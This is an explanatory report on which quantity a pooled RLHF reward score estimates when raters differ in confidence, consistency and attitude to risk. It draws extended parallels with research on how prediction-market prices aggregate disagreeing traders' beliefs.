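# What pooled human feedback estimates when raters differ in confidence

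## What raters supply and what a single score could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of the models' output. Developers use it when they cannot specify in advance what makes an answer good, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and each pick is recorded as a preference label. A reward model learns from many preference labels to give each answer a single numerical score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

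Raters often disagree, and they differ in how sure they are, how consistently they choose and how much risk they will accept. A pooled reward score reduces all of this to one number per answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes standard practice as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is reasonable where a shared truth exists, but where people simply want different things, the score must measure something else. In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that an estimate approaches as the data grow without limit. A pooled reward score has several candidate estimands, which do not always rank the same answer first.

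### From two answers to a trained model

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Answer A, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, since political positions change. Answer B, from Flan-T5-XXL, gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred A.

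Raters usually see the two answers side by side and often have more than two options for comparing them. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary signal before training, keeping only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

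All the labels then go into one pool, usually without the raters' names. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that large datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per rater to model each person separately. If ten labels on one pair split six to four, they might come from ten people with settled and opposite views or from one person who wavers, and the pool would be the same either way.

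To turn labels into scores, developers fit the Bradley–Terry model, which needs one piece of vocabulary. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). It is zero at even chances, about 1 at a probability of 0.73, about 2 at 0.88, and negative below one half. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), where r is the score. Solving for the probability gives

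P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score by itself has no natural zero.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For each label the model incurs a penalty, the logistic loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

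Suppose the reward model initially gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers the same score. The probability is then one half, and the loss on this label is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if A's score rises to 2 above B's, and rises to 2.13 if A's score drops to 2 below B's. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the pool, so the fitted scores are a compromise where labels conflict. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitted scores reproduce the choice probabilities in the data whenever some set of scores can. Otherwise, the fit comes as close as possible to those probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears. For a pool of many people, the choice probability is the chance that a randomly drawn rater picks A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*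 (2026) writes this as the plain average of the raters' individual choice probabilities.

In the last stage the language model trains to maximise

average score of its answers − λ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Notation varies between papers. Liu and colleagues write τ for λ, then rename it β when they reach direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates the penalty weight λ from the noise in the raters' choices,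 which DPO combines in a single β. This report uses λ only for the penalty weight and β only for a property of raters.

Disagreement among raters is still a problem when training skips the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces an explicit score with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

### Three things that go by the name of confidence

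The rater who chose the Ramaphosa answer could be "confident" in three senses. Strength of preference is how much better the rater finds one answer than the other. Rater consistency, β, is how reliably a rater's choices follow their own reward gaps. Stated confidence is how sure the rater says they are, as a probability or on a graded scale.

How strongly a rater prefers an answer, how confident they are, and how reliably they pick it can easily vary independently. A copy-editor may find one phrasing only slightly better than another and still pick it every time. A tired rater may care a great deal which answer wins and still click the wrong one. A rater can report being 95% sure of a slight preference. On the South African question, a rater might be only 60% sure that Ramaphosa holds the office but think a correct answer is far better than a false one.

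The literature does not always distinguish between confidence, consistency and strength of preference. *MixDPO* (2026) rightly objects that using a single fixed β assumes every label reflects the same "confidence, consistency, or decisiveness". But it uses all three terms for one parameter, and it also describes a small β as a sign of weaker preferences.

With consistency included, the formula becomes

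P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is now the rater's own. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. As β grows without limit the rater always picks the answer they value more, which is how *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes the two extremes.

Strength and consistency enter this formula only as a product. A rater with a gap of 1 and a β of 2, another with a gap of 2 and a β of 1, and a third with a gap of 6 and a β of one third all pick A with probability 0.88. A million repetitions would give a precise estimate of that probability but would not help us tell the three raters apart. We can still infer which answer a rater prefers, since a rater with any positive β picks the answer they favour more than half the time, but we can't infer how strongly they prefer it.

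Economists who study consumer choice faced this problem earlier. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that the standard choice formula multiplies people's tastes by a scale factor, and that choice data can identify only the product. Analysts often say that they set the scale to 1, which Hess and Rose consider another way of saying that they cannot estimate it. They also argue that models which claimed to separate random differences in scale from differences in taste had only fitted more flexible distributions to the product. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, find that reported parameters depend on arbitrary decisions about normalisation.

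The same algebra holds for preference labels. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that multiplying all the rewards for a prompt and the noise in the choices by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Echenique and colleagues use a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. Choice probabilities in their model also depend on a product, that of the utility gap and the threshold. A rater who waits for a lot of evidence can therefore produce the same choices as a hasty rater with stronger feelings.

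Separating the factors requires outside information about one of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states formally that nobody can identify β without a calibration reward function, meaning some comparisons whose reward gaps are already known. A small experiment in *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* illustrates what that would take. One subject clicked on the redder of two coloured boxes 6,100 times. The experimenters had set the amount of red, so they knew the true gap on each trial and could count every mistake (about nine per cent) as an error of perception. Questions of fact with known answers allow something similar, but there is no independent measure of how much better one poem is than another.

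In practice, stronger preferences are probably also more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called an answer "much" better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had said "slightly". With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. Participants did not pick the same side again in about a quarter of the "much better" comparisons, so a strong preference does not guarantee a consistent one.

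Asking raters directly does not settle the matter either. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models with raters' own reports of whether a preference was clear or slight, and gained 0.6 percentage points on a standard benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The paper attributes the small gain partly to noise in the self-reports. Those reports also measure the strength of a preference, which is different from a rater's stated probability of being right. The usual interfaces do not collect that probability.

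### Attitude to risk

A rater's attitude to risk is a fourth, separate trait. It is the willingness to trade a safe, middling outcome for a gamble that might turn out better or worse.

In the South African president example, a rater might think it 70% likely that Ramaphosa is still in office. One answer names him without hedging, which the rater values at 10 if right and 0 if wrong. The other names no one and links to the government's website, which is worth 6 either way. Naming him is worth 7 on average, so a risk-neutral rater picks that answer. A risk-averse rater, for whom the step from 0 to 6 matters much more than the step from 6 to 10, may pick the link. For example, if satisfaction grows with the square root of value, naming him averages 2.21 and the link gives 2.45. The two raters may both be consistent and still produce opposite labels from the same belief.

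The usual formal treatment is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. It shows that if a person's choices among gambles meet certain coherence conditions, one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The utilities then include the person's attitude to risk, as the square root does above. Lambert doubts that raters meet these conditions, since preferences drift over time and can change even with how the options are displayed.

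### What the score might estimate

Lambert compares a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. The question about the president has a right answer, so raters who disagree hold different beliefs, and pooling their ratings combines evidence. The choice between poems has no right answer, so pooling combines preferences. Combined evidence and combined preferences are the main candidates for what a single pooled score could mean. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical challenge as deciding which target to estimate before fitting a richer model.

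| Candidate | Question of fact | Question of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Mean belief: the average of raters' probabilities that an answer is correct (a linear pool) | Sensible | No meaning, as there is nothing to believe |
| Median belief, or majority preference | Sensible if most raters do better than chance and their errors are not all alike | Sensible as a vote; ignores strength |
| Average utility: the mean value that raters give to an answer | May help decide what to tell a user, but is no evidence of what is true | Sensible if raters' values share a unit |
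| Average log-odds (on beliefs, a logarithmic pool) | Sensible, with great influence for the nearly certain | Averages each rater's gap times their β, so consistent raters count for more |
| Weighted mixture of any of these | Sensible if the weights follow accuracy | Needs a reason why some people's tastes should count for more |

The choice matters even on a plain question of fact. Suppose three raters put the probability that Ramaphosa is president at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.99. The mean is 0.73 and the median is 0.6. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.86, because near-certainty has a large effect on that scale. Which figure is best depends on whether the third rater knows something the others don't or is just overconfident. A preference label records none of these probabilities. A consistent rater will pick the Ramaphosa answer whether they are 60% or 99% sure.

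For matters of taste, researchers disagree over whether to use average utility or some form of voting. Echenique and colleagues aim for average utility and show that it cannot be recovered from choices alone when raters differ. Halpern and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a normative decision that standard training makes implicitly. Over many answers, the rule it uses resembles the Borda count, a voting method.

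Average utility and majority preference can disagree even on a single pair. Suppose raters compare two goldfish poems, A and B, and that they are all equally consistent (β = 1) and measure value in a common unit. Thirty per cent of them prefer A, with a reward gap of +4, and the other 70% prefer B, with a gap of −1. The average gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5, so A has the higher average utility even though most raters prefer B. A reward model trained on their pooled labels still has to give each poem one score.

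## What a prediction-market price measures when traders disagree

Prediction markets also reduce the views of people who disagree to a single number, the price, and economists have argued for two decades about what it measures. Traders bet on questions that will eventually have a right answer, so the price pools their beliefs. Their tastes also affect the price, but mainly through how much risk each trader will take.

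The basic contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A matching contract pays one dollar if the event does not happen. Holding both guarantees a dollar, so the two prices should add up to one dollar. When the first contract trades at 60 cents, journalists usually report a 60% chance of the event, though each trader may have a different probability in mind. The price depends on how much each trader buys, which depends on their money and attitude to risk as well as their beliefs.

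### Traders who bet everything

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, starts with the simplest kind of trader, who has a fixed budget and a belief q, the probability they give to the event. Budgets are unrelated to beliefs. Traders cannot influence the price, π, and they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings. Each trader spends their whole budget on the "yes" contract if q is above π, and on the "no" contract if q is below π. If a contract costs 60 cents and seems worth 61, the thousandth looks as good a purchase as the first, so the trader has no reason to hold back.

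The price then follows from counting contracts. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, the university-run exchange that Manski has in mind, one dollar buys one "yes" and one "no". If the traders bring Y dollars in total, there are Y "yes" contracts to go round. The traders with beliefs above π hold Y × (share of traders above π) dollars, and at a price of π this buys them Y × (share above π) / π contracts. Demand equals supply when

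π = share of traders with beliefs above π.

At a price of 0.33, a third of the traders think the event's probability is higher than that, and the rest think it is lower. At any price above 0.5, most traders think the probability is higher than the price.

This only limits the mean belief to a range. The mean is highest when the share π of traders above the price are completely certain the event will happen and the remaining 1 − π are just below the price. It is then close to π + (1 − π)π, or 2π − π². The mean is lowest when the share π are just above the price and everyone else is at zero, which makes it close to π². It can lie anywhere between these limits. The price is the midpoint of the range, whose width is 2π(1 − π), so prices near zero or one are much more informative about the mean than prices near one half.

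Manski applies this to a contract on the exchange Tradesports that would pay if Saddam Hussein was out of power in Iraq by June 2003. The contract cost 0.75 at the start of October 2002, and economists had interpreted such prices as the probability of war. Under Manski's assumptions, the price implies that 75% of the traders put the probability above 0.75, and that their mean belief was between 0.56 and 0.94.

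The price also does not show how far the traders disagree. They might all have put the probability close to 0.75, or three quarters might have been nearly sure that Hussein would fall and one quarter nearly sure that he would not. A six-to-four split in a pool of preference labels is ambiguous in much the same way.

Manski shows that the price need not change when traders learn from it and revise their beliefs. If each trader's belief moves only part of the way towards the price, it stays on the same side of the price, so the same people buy and the same people sell.

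### Traders who hold something back

Few people would stake all they have on a one-cent advantage. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply to Manski with traders whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. For such a trader every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A trader with wealth y chooses the number of contracts, x, that maximises

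q × log(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) × log(y − xπ).

The first term covers the case where the event happens and each contract gains 1 − π. The second covers the case where it doesn't and each contract loses π. The best choice is

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)),

where a negative x means selling. Purchases are proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price. In equilibrium all the purchases and sales cancel, so the sum of y(q − π) over the traders is zero. The price must then equal the mean belief weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, this is the plain mean, or in other words a linear pool with equal weights.

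A different form of caution gives a different average. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study traders with constant absolute risk aversion, who would accept or refuse a given bet in dollars however rich they were. Their utility is −e^(−c × wealth), where c measures risk aversion and its inverse, 1/c, is called risk tolerance. The number of contracts they want is

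x = (1/c) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of π).

When total demand is zero, the log-odds of the price equal the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance. This is a logarithmic pool. The price does not depend on the traders' wealth, and it stays the same if everyone's risk aversion is multiplied by the same number.

Pennock and Wellman see this as an answer to an old complaint, that when statisticians combine experts' probabilities, the weights they often give each expert tend to be arbitrary. Pennock and Wellman quote French's objection that calling one expert twice as good as another is "a figure of speech, not an arithmetic statement". In their market, the weight has a definite meaning because it comes from how much risk a trader will bear. They describe low risk aversion as, in a sense, greater confidence in one's beliefs, but a trader can be willing to take risks without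 being well informed or even feeling sure. As one trader's risk aversion falls towards zero, the price in their model moves all the way to that trader's belief, however little the trader knows.

### Five traders, several prices

Suppose five equally wealthy traders give an event probabilities of 0.95, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. The table compares the prices they would produce under each attitude to risk, with the median belief for reference. It also shows what happens if the most confident trader becomes more confident, or has four times the weight of each of the others.

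| | Beliefs as given | 0.95 becomes 0.99 | The 0.95 trader has four times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median belief, counting heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic utility (linear pool) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion (logarithmic pool) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

In the last column, the confident trader has four times the money in the second and third rows and four times the risk tolerance in the bottom row.

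With only five traders, the share whose beliefs exceed the price changes in jumps. At the risk-neutral price of 0.30, the most confident trader spends their whole budget on "yes", which is 20% of the money. The trader whose belief is exactly 0.30 is indifferent and can split their budget evenly, which adds 10% and brings the total to the 30% the formula requires. Manski avoids such ties by assuming a continuous spread of beliefs. The mean belief, 0.36, lies well within Manski's limits for this price, 0.09 and 0.51.

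Raising the confident trader's belief from 0.95 to 0.99 doesn't change the price if traders are risk-neutral, because that trader spends the whole budget on "yes" either way. If traders have logarithmic utility, the price rises by less than a percentage point. The logarithmic pool rises by eight points, because the trader's log-odds rise from 2.9 to 4.6. The linear and logarithmic pools gave almost the same answer for the original beliefs only because of the particular numbers used.

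Fixed budgets can also produce prices that are hard to defend as a summary of the traders' opinions. If two risk-neutral traders with equal budgets put an event's probability at 0.9 and 0.6, the price is 0.6, and the surer trader has no effect on it. Pennock and Wellman report that Eisenberg and Gale, who proposed a betting scheme of this kind in 1959, called such results pathological. Pennock and Wellman blame the arbitrary budgets and prefer to let risk aversion limit the bets.

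### Best case or worst case?

Manski says that the assumptions behind the 0.56-to-0.94 range "may constitute a best-case scenario", while Wolfers and Zitzewitz call the same assumptions "a worst-case scenario". They differ because they are comparing the assumptions with different alternatives.

Manski considers the model generous because it leaves out many complications. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price depends on both budgets and beliefs, and the limits apply only to the budget-weighted mean belief. If traders are risk-averse, the price also depends on their risk preferences. An observer who sees only the price doesn't know how traders' budgets relate to their beliefs or how risk-averse they are.

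Wolfers and Zitzewitz compare how traders with different attitudes to risk respond to a price. A risk-neutral trader buys as much as possible when the price is below their belief and sells as much as possible when it is above. A risk-averse trader buys more the further the price falls below their belief. For most of the utility functions Wolfers and Zitzewitz plot, demand is nearly linear while beliefs are within 10 or 20 percentage points of the price. When demand is linear, the price equals the traders' mean belief.

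Their simulations support this for moderate disagreement. When beliefs are spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the mean belief, though the gap is larger in the risk-neutral model. Doubling the spread widens the gaps, but they stay small at ordinary levels of risk aversion. The gaps are largest when prices are near zero or one. Traders who are less risk-averse than those with logarithmic utility pull the price towards one half, and more risk-averse traders push it towards the extremes.

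Wolfers and Zitzewitz examined the 2004 American presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 0.55, while polls suggested that 62% of the public thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked for distributions of belief that would produce both figures, assuming that beliefs were distributed the same way among traders and poll respondents. Across three shapes of distribution and seven assumptions about risk, the implied mean belief ranged only from 0.542 to 0.586, whereas Manski's limits on the mean belief for the same price are 0.30 and 0.80. Prices near one half tend to be close to the mean belief under most assumptions, so the example is an easy one, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz partly concede.

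Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had direct data on beliefs from *Probability Football*, a free online contest that asked players for the probability that each team would win in American professional football. Four seasons produced 1.4 million reports, about 1,320 per game. The scoring rule gave 100 − 400(w − q)² points, where q is the reported probability and w is 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost, so honest reports earned the most points on average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the roughly 40% of players who often reported complete certainty, a losing strategy, and compared the remaining reports with real-money prices on the same games. Prices stayed close to the mean and median report. Where they differed, the prices were more extreme, as one would expect from very cautious traders.

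The best match came from a relative risk aversion of about 5, on a scale where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 is logarithmic utility. Someone at 5 would pay about 2.4% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose them a tenth of it, compared with 0.5% for someone with logarithmic utility. A second comparison, between survey answers about the chance of a large rise in share prices and the prices of stock options, suggested a value of 1 or 2. In both comparisons, the people reporting beliefs were not the people trading, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that such comparisons are not a robust way to measure risk aversion. They take the results as evidence that traders are at least moderately risk-averse, which counts against the risk-neutral model.

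Gjerstad, in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, similarly concludes that the price is very near traders' mean belief when their risk aversion is near empirical estimates and the distribution of their beliefs is plausible.

This is a convincing answer to Manski when beliefs cluster around one value, but it is weaker when a group is split into camps. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that their generalisation may fail when beliefs are widely dispersed, especially if they have two peaks. Their model also gives a mean weighted by wealth, which could be far from the average person's belief if wealth and opinion are correlated.

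### Accuracy without an average

Marginal Revolution's blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* accepts that Manski has shown the price is not the mean belief, but questions whether anyone claimed it was. Supporters of these markets claim that prices predict events well, and Manski offers no other way of combining the same information that would predict better. The post therefore calls his paper "something of a red herring".

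If a market price predicts the answer to a factual question well, it has little need to match the traders' average belief, because the purpose of pooling beliefs is to learn about the world. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that two mock entrants to a 2003 football contest, which submitted market prices as their probabilities, came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasters' own probabilities, so any gap between the price and the mean there was presumably an improvement.

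However, the reply depends on testing prices against outcomes. Accurate election forecasts don't guarantee accurate prices in a market with few or unusual traders. *Crowds Believe in You* finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. It also notes that randomly placed trades on Manifold, a play-money site, had moved prices for weeks, with a larger effect where there were fewer traders. Traders correct a mistake only if some of them notice it and are willing to bet against it.

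### When an algorithm sets the price

In many online markets, traders deal with an automated market maker rather than with one another. This program always offers to buy or sell, and it raises its price a little with each purchase. It keeps trade going when buyers and sellers are scarce, and it also adds another participant to the pool.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, show that if everyone has constant absolute risk aversion and traders return to the program repeatedly, the price converges to the logarithmic pool, whatever order they trade in. The pool includes the market-making program, which has its own starting belief and risk tolerance. If the program opens at even chances and has the same risk tolerance as each of the five traders above, the price settles at 0.39 instead of 0.37. If it has as much risk tolerance as all five together,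 the price settles at 0.44.

Designers set this tolerance with the liquidity parameter. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) shows that every value of this parameter has a drawback. The paper splits the error in a price into three parts: the traders' limited information, the bias introduced by the market maker, and the gap between the current price and the price at which trading will settle. The first part disappears as the number of traders grows. Raising the liquidity parameter increases the market maker's bias, while lowering it means that more trades are needed before the price settles.

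Yu and colleagues show that under constant relative risk aversion, the assumption Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to the football data, the final price also depends on starting wealth and on who trades first. In one of their examples, two traders give an outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The price settles at about 0.36 when the trader who believes 0.2 has 12 units of wealth and the other has 8, and at about 0.44 when the amounts are reversed. The order of trading matters much less than wealth in most of their cases, and its effect vanishes as the number of randomly arriving traders grows.

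When traders are risk-neutral and have unlimited budgets, the price never settles, because each trader in turn moves it to their own belief. With limited budgets, the price in one widely used market design converges to the median belief, according to an earlier result that Yu and colleagues cite. For the five traders, that would be 0.25, compared with 0.30 when the same people trade on an exchange. What the price measures therefore depends on the market's rules as well as on the traders.

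### Evidence from Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets have since grown enormously, and researchers can now see both who trades and at what price. For *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) obtained anonymised records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, covering the month before the 2024 presidential election. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Influence was even more uneven, with accounts that made more than 5,000 trades representing 0.2% of users and 78.7% of the dollar volume. People who traded only once made up 13% of users and 0.1% of the volume.

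Crane and Strumpf assume, as their benchmark, that the price is the mean belief weighted by dollars. If so, the price came mostly from at most a few percent of traders. One-time traders put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while the heaviest traders put 64% of theirs on Donald Trump. Among people with ten or fewer trades, those from more Republican areas bet more on Republicans, but there was no such link among people with over 100 trades. Volume is an imperfect measure of weight, though, because someone who buys and sells the same contract all day generates a lot of volume while holding a small stake.

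Crane and Strumpf argue that the financially motivated traders made the prices accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about whose money moved the price. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the national race, Kalshi scored 0.185 and the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But this is a single event, which Trump won, so the ranking mostly reflects which forecasts gave him a higher chance. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so they add less evidence than seven independent races would. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi scored 0.090, just ahead of the polling website FiveThirtyEight at 0.094. In 24 House districts, where traders had put in just $236,000, Kalshi was clearly behind.

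A study of Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain, found a similar pattern of influence. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts and found that roughly 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome, The Jerusalem Post reports. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers attributes these markets' accuracy to an informed minority rather than to the wisdom of crowds, the usual explanation.

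Larger trades don't always make a price more accurate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that in political markets on Kalshi, larger trades are associated with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to one half.

Researchers have also checked whether events happen as often as prices imply. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, used more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones win far less often than their buyers need to break even, while expensive ones earn a small profit. Horse-race betting has long shown the same favourite–longshot bias. On Polymarket, the result depends on how the trades are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar when they pooled all the money, though with a wide margin of error,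 and 6.3 cents when they weighted every contract equally. When they grouped related contracts and weighted each group equally, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents.

We cannot infer the traders' attitude to risk from this bias alone. In the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, traders with little risk aversion pull prices towards one half, which would make long shots too expensive. The football data suggested the opposite, with prices more extreme than beliefs. The newer studies, however, compare prices with outcomes and do not record beliefs, so long shots could be overpriced because of how traders bet or because traders overestimate their chances. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe say they cannot identify a single explanation from their evidence.

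Even on one exchange, the relation between price and probability depends on the type of contract and how close it is to expiry. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million trades on sports results at Kalshi. Prices matched the frequency of wins almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life, but much less well near expiry. Bets that several teams would all win cost more than the prices of the separate bets implied.

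Economists nevertheless find the prices useful. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) combines the prices of Kalshi contracts on whether monthly inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on into a distribution of possible outcomes. The distribution's mean predicted consumer-price inflation with a typical error of 0.17 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that inflation would repeat its last value. A wide distribution could mean that all the traders are unsure in the same way or that each is nearly certain of a different figure, so its width does not measure disagreement.

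### From traders to raters

Some of this carries over to pooled ratings, where raters who supply more preference labels count for more, as traders who stake more do in a market. A rater who judges 1,000 pairs contributes as many terms to the average loss as 100 raters who judge ten pairs each. Developers who take the reward score for a typical rater's view could be as wrong as someone who took the Kalshi price for a typical customer's view.

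Traders, however, risk money to influence the price. On Kalshi, one-time traders lost 56 cents per dollar, while the heaviest traders made 1.5 cents per dollar. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that if accurate traders grow richer over time, a wealth-weighted mean may predict better than an unweighted one. Raters have no budget to lose, so a prolific rater keeps the same influence even if their judgement is poor. Justifying extra weight for more confident raters would need separate evidence that they are right more often.

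Raters also have no price to respond to. A trader with a belief of 0.30 buys at 0.20 and sells at 0.40, and the size of the trade depends on the gap between belief and price. A rater deciding which of two answers is correct only has to judge which is more than 50% likely to be right, so a plain label doesn't show how sure they are. With graded ratings, the loss used in training can affect how the ratings combine, much as traders' attitudes to risk affect how their beliefs combine in a market price. So on questions of fact, ordinary preference labels are more like the 2004 opinion polls, in which 62% expected Bush to win, than like the market price of 0.55. Only one of the five traders in the example thinks the event more likely than not. If they were perfectly consistent raters, 20% of their labels would favour it, which is lower than any figure in the table.

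Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly and paying them by a scoring rule that rewards honest and accurate answers. This would reveal how far they disagree as well as their average belief. Raters' answers about who is the South African president could be scored this way, because someone can look up who holds the office, but their answers about which of two goldfish poems is better could not, because no later event settles the question. For the same reason, nobody can defend a pooled score for the poems by citing its forecasting record, and Manski's question about which average it represents cannot be dismissed as irrelevant.

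## How one rater's judgement becomes a label

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a factual question, A and B, and exactly one is correct. A careful rater picks A if their probability p that A is correct is above one half, and otherwise picks B. A rater who is 51% sure of A therefore gives the same preference label as one who is 99% sure.

### What a vote share reveals about beliefs

Let s be the share of raters who pick A, and assume for now that they are honest and perfectly consistent. If s is above one half, most raters put p above one half, so the median belief is also above one half. A developer who sees only the labels can't locate the median more precisely than that.

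The labels also limit the mean belief to a range. The mean is highest when everyone who picked A is certain of it and everyone who picked B was just short of picking A. It is lowest when those who picked A were barely persuaded and those who picked B are certain that A is wrong:

highest mean = s × 1 + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 + s)/2

lowest mean = s × ½ + (1 − s) × 0 = s/2.

If 70% of raters pick A, the average probability of A being right, across all raters, can lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.85. So a clear majority can favour an answer that the raters, on average, think is probably wrong.

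This is Manski's reasoning about market prices, with a fixed threshold of one half in place of the price. His range of possible mean beliefs narrows as the price approaches zero or one, but the range for labels is always 0.5 wide. Even a unanimous vote for A is compatible with any mean belief from 0.5 to 1. Hiring more raters makes s more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

### How inconsistency can help

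Real raters sometimes pick the answer they think is less likely to be correct. If they do this more often on close calls, we can use how often they do it to estimate how sure they are. Suppose a rater values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and believes A is the correct one with probability p. The gap in expected reward between A and B is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is 0.02 for the rater who is 51% sure and 0.98 for the one who is 99% sure. With a consistency β of 4, the first rater picks A 52% of the time and the second 98% of the time, so we could tell them apart by observing repeated choices.

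The same effect works across a pool. When β × gap is small, the choice probability is close to ½ + β × gap/4. Averaging this over raters with the same β gives

s ≈ ½ + β × (mean belief − ½)/2.

The five traders in the market example had a mean belief of 0.36. If they were perfectly consistent raters, they would give the event 20% of their votes, and the mean could not be recovered from that share. If they were noisier, each with a β of 1, they would give it about 43%, and someone who knew β could work back to the mean of 0.36.

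β is usually unknown, and choices alone identify only the product of β and the gap. For repeated answers to show how sure a rater is, the slips must also depend on the gap. A rater who clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever the question, picks A 95% of the time at either level of belief, so repeating the question would show only how careless the rater is.

### When attitude to risk affects the label

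A flat fee for each label carries no risk, so a rater's attitude to risk has nothing to act on. It also drops out if the platform pays the same bonus for a correct pick of either answer. Let u stand for the satisfaction a rater gets from a sum of money. Picking A gives an average satisfaction of p × u(bonus) + (1 − p) × u(nothing), and picking B swaps the two probabilities. The advantage of A is

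(2p − 1) × (u(bonus) − u(nothing)),

which is positive whenever p is above one half, for anyone who likes money. Cautious and adventurous raters with the same belief give the same label.

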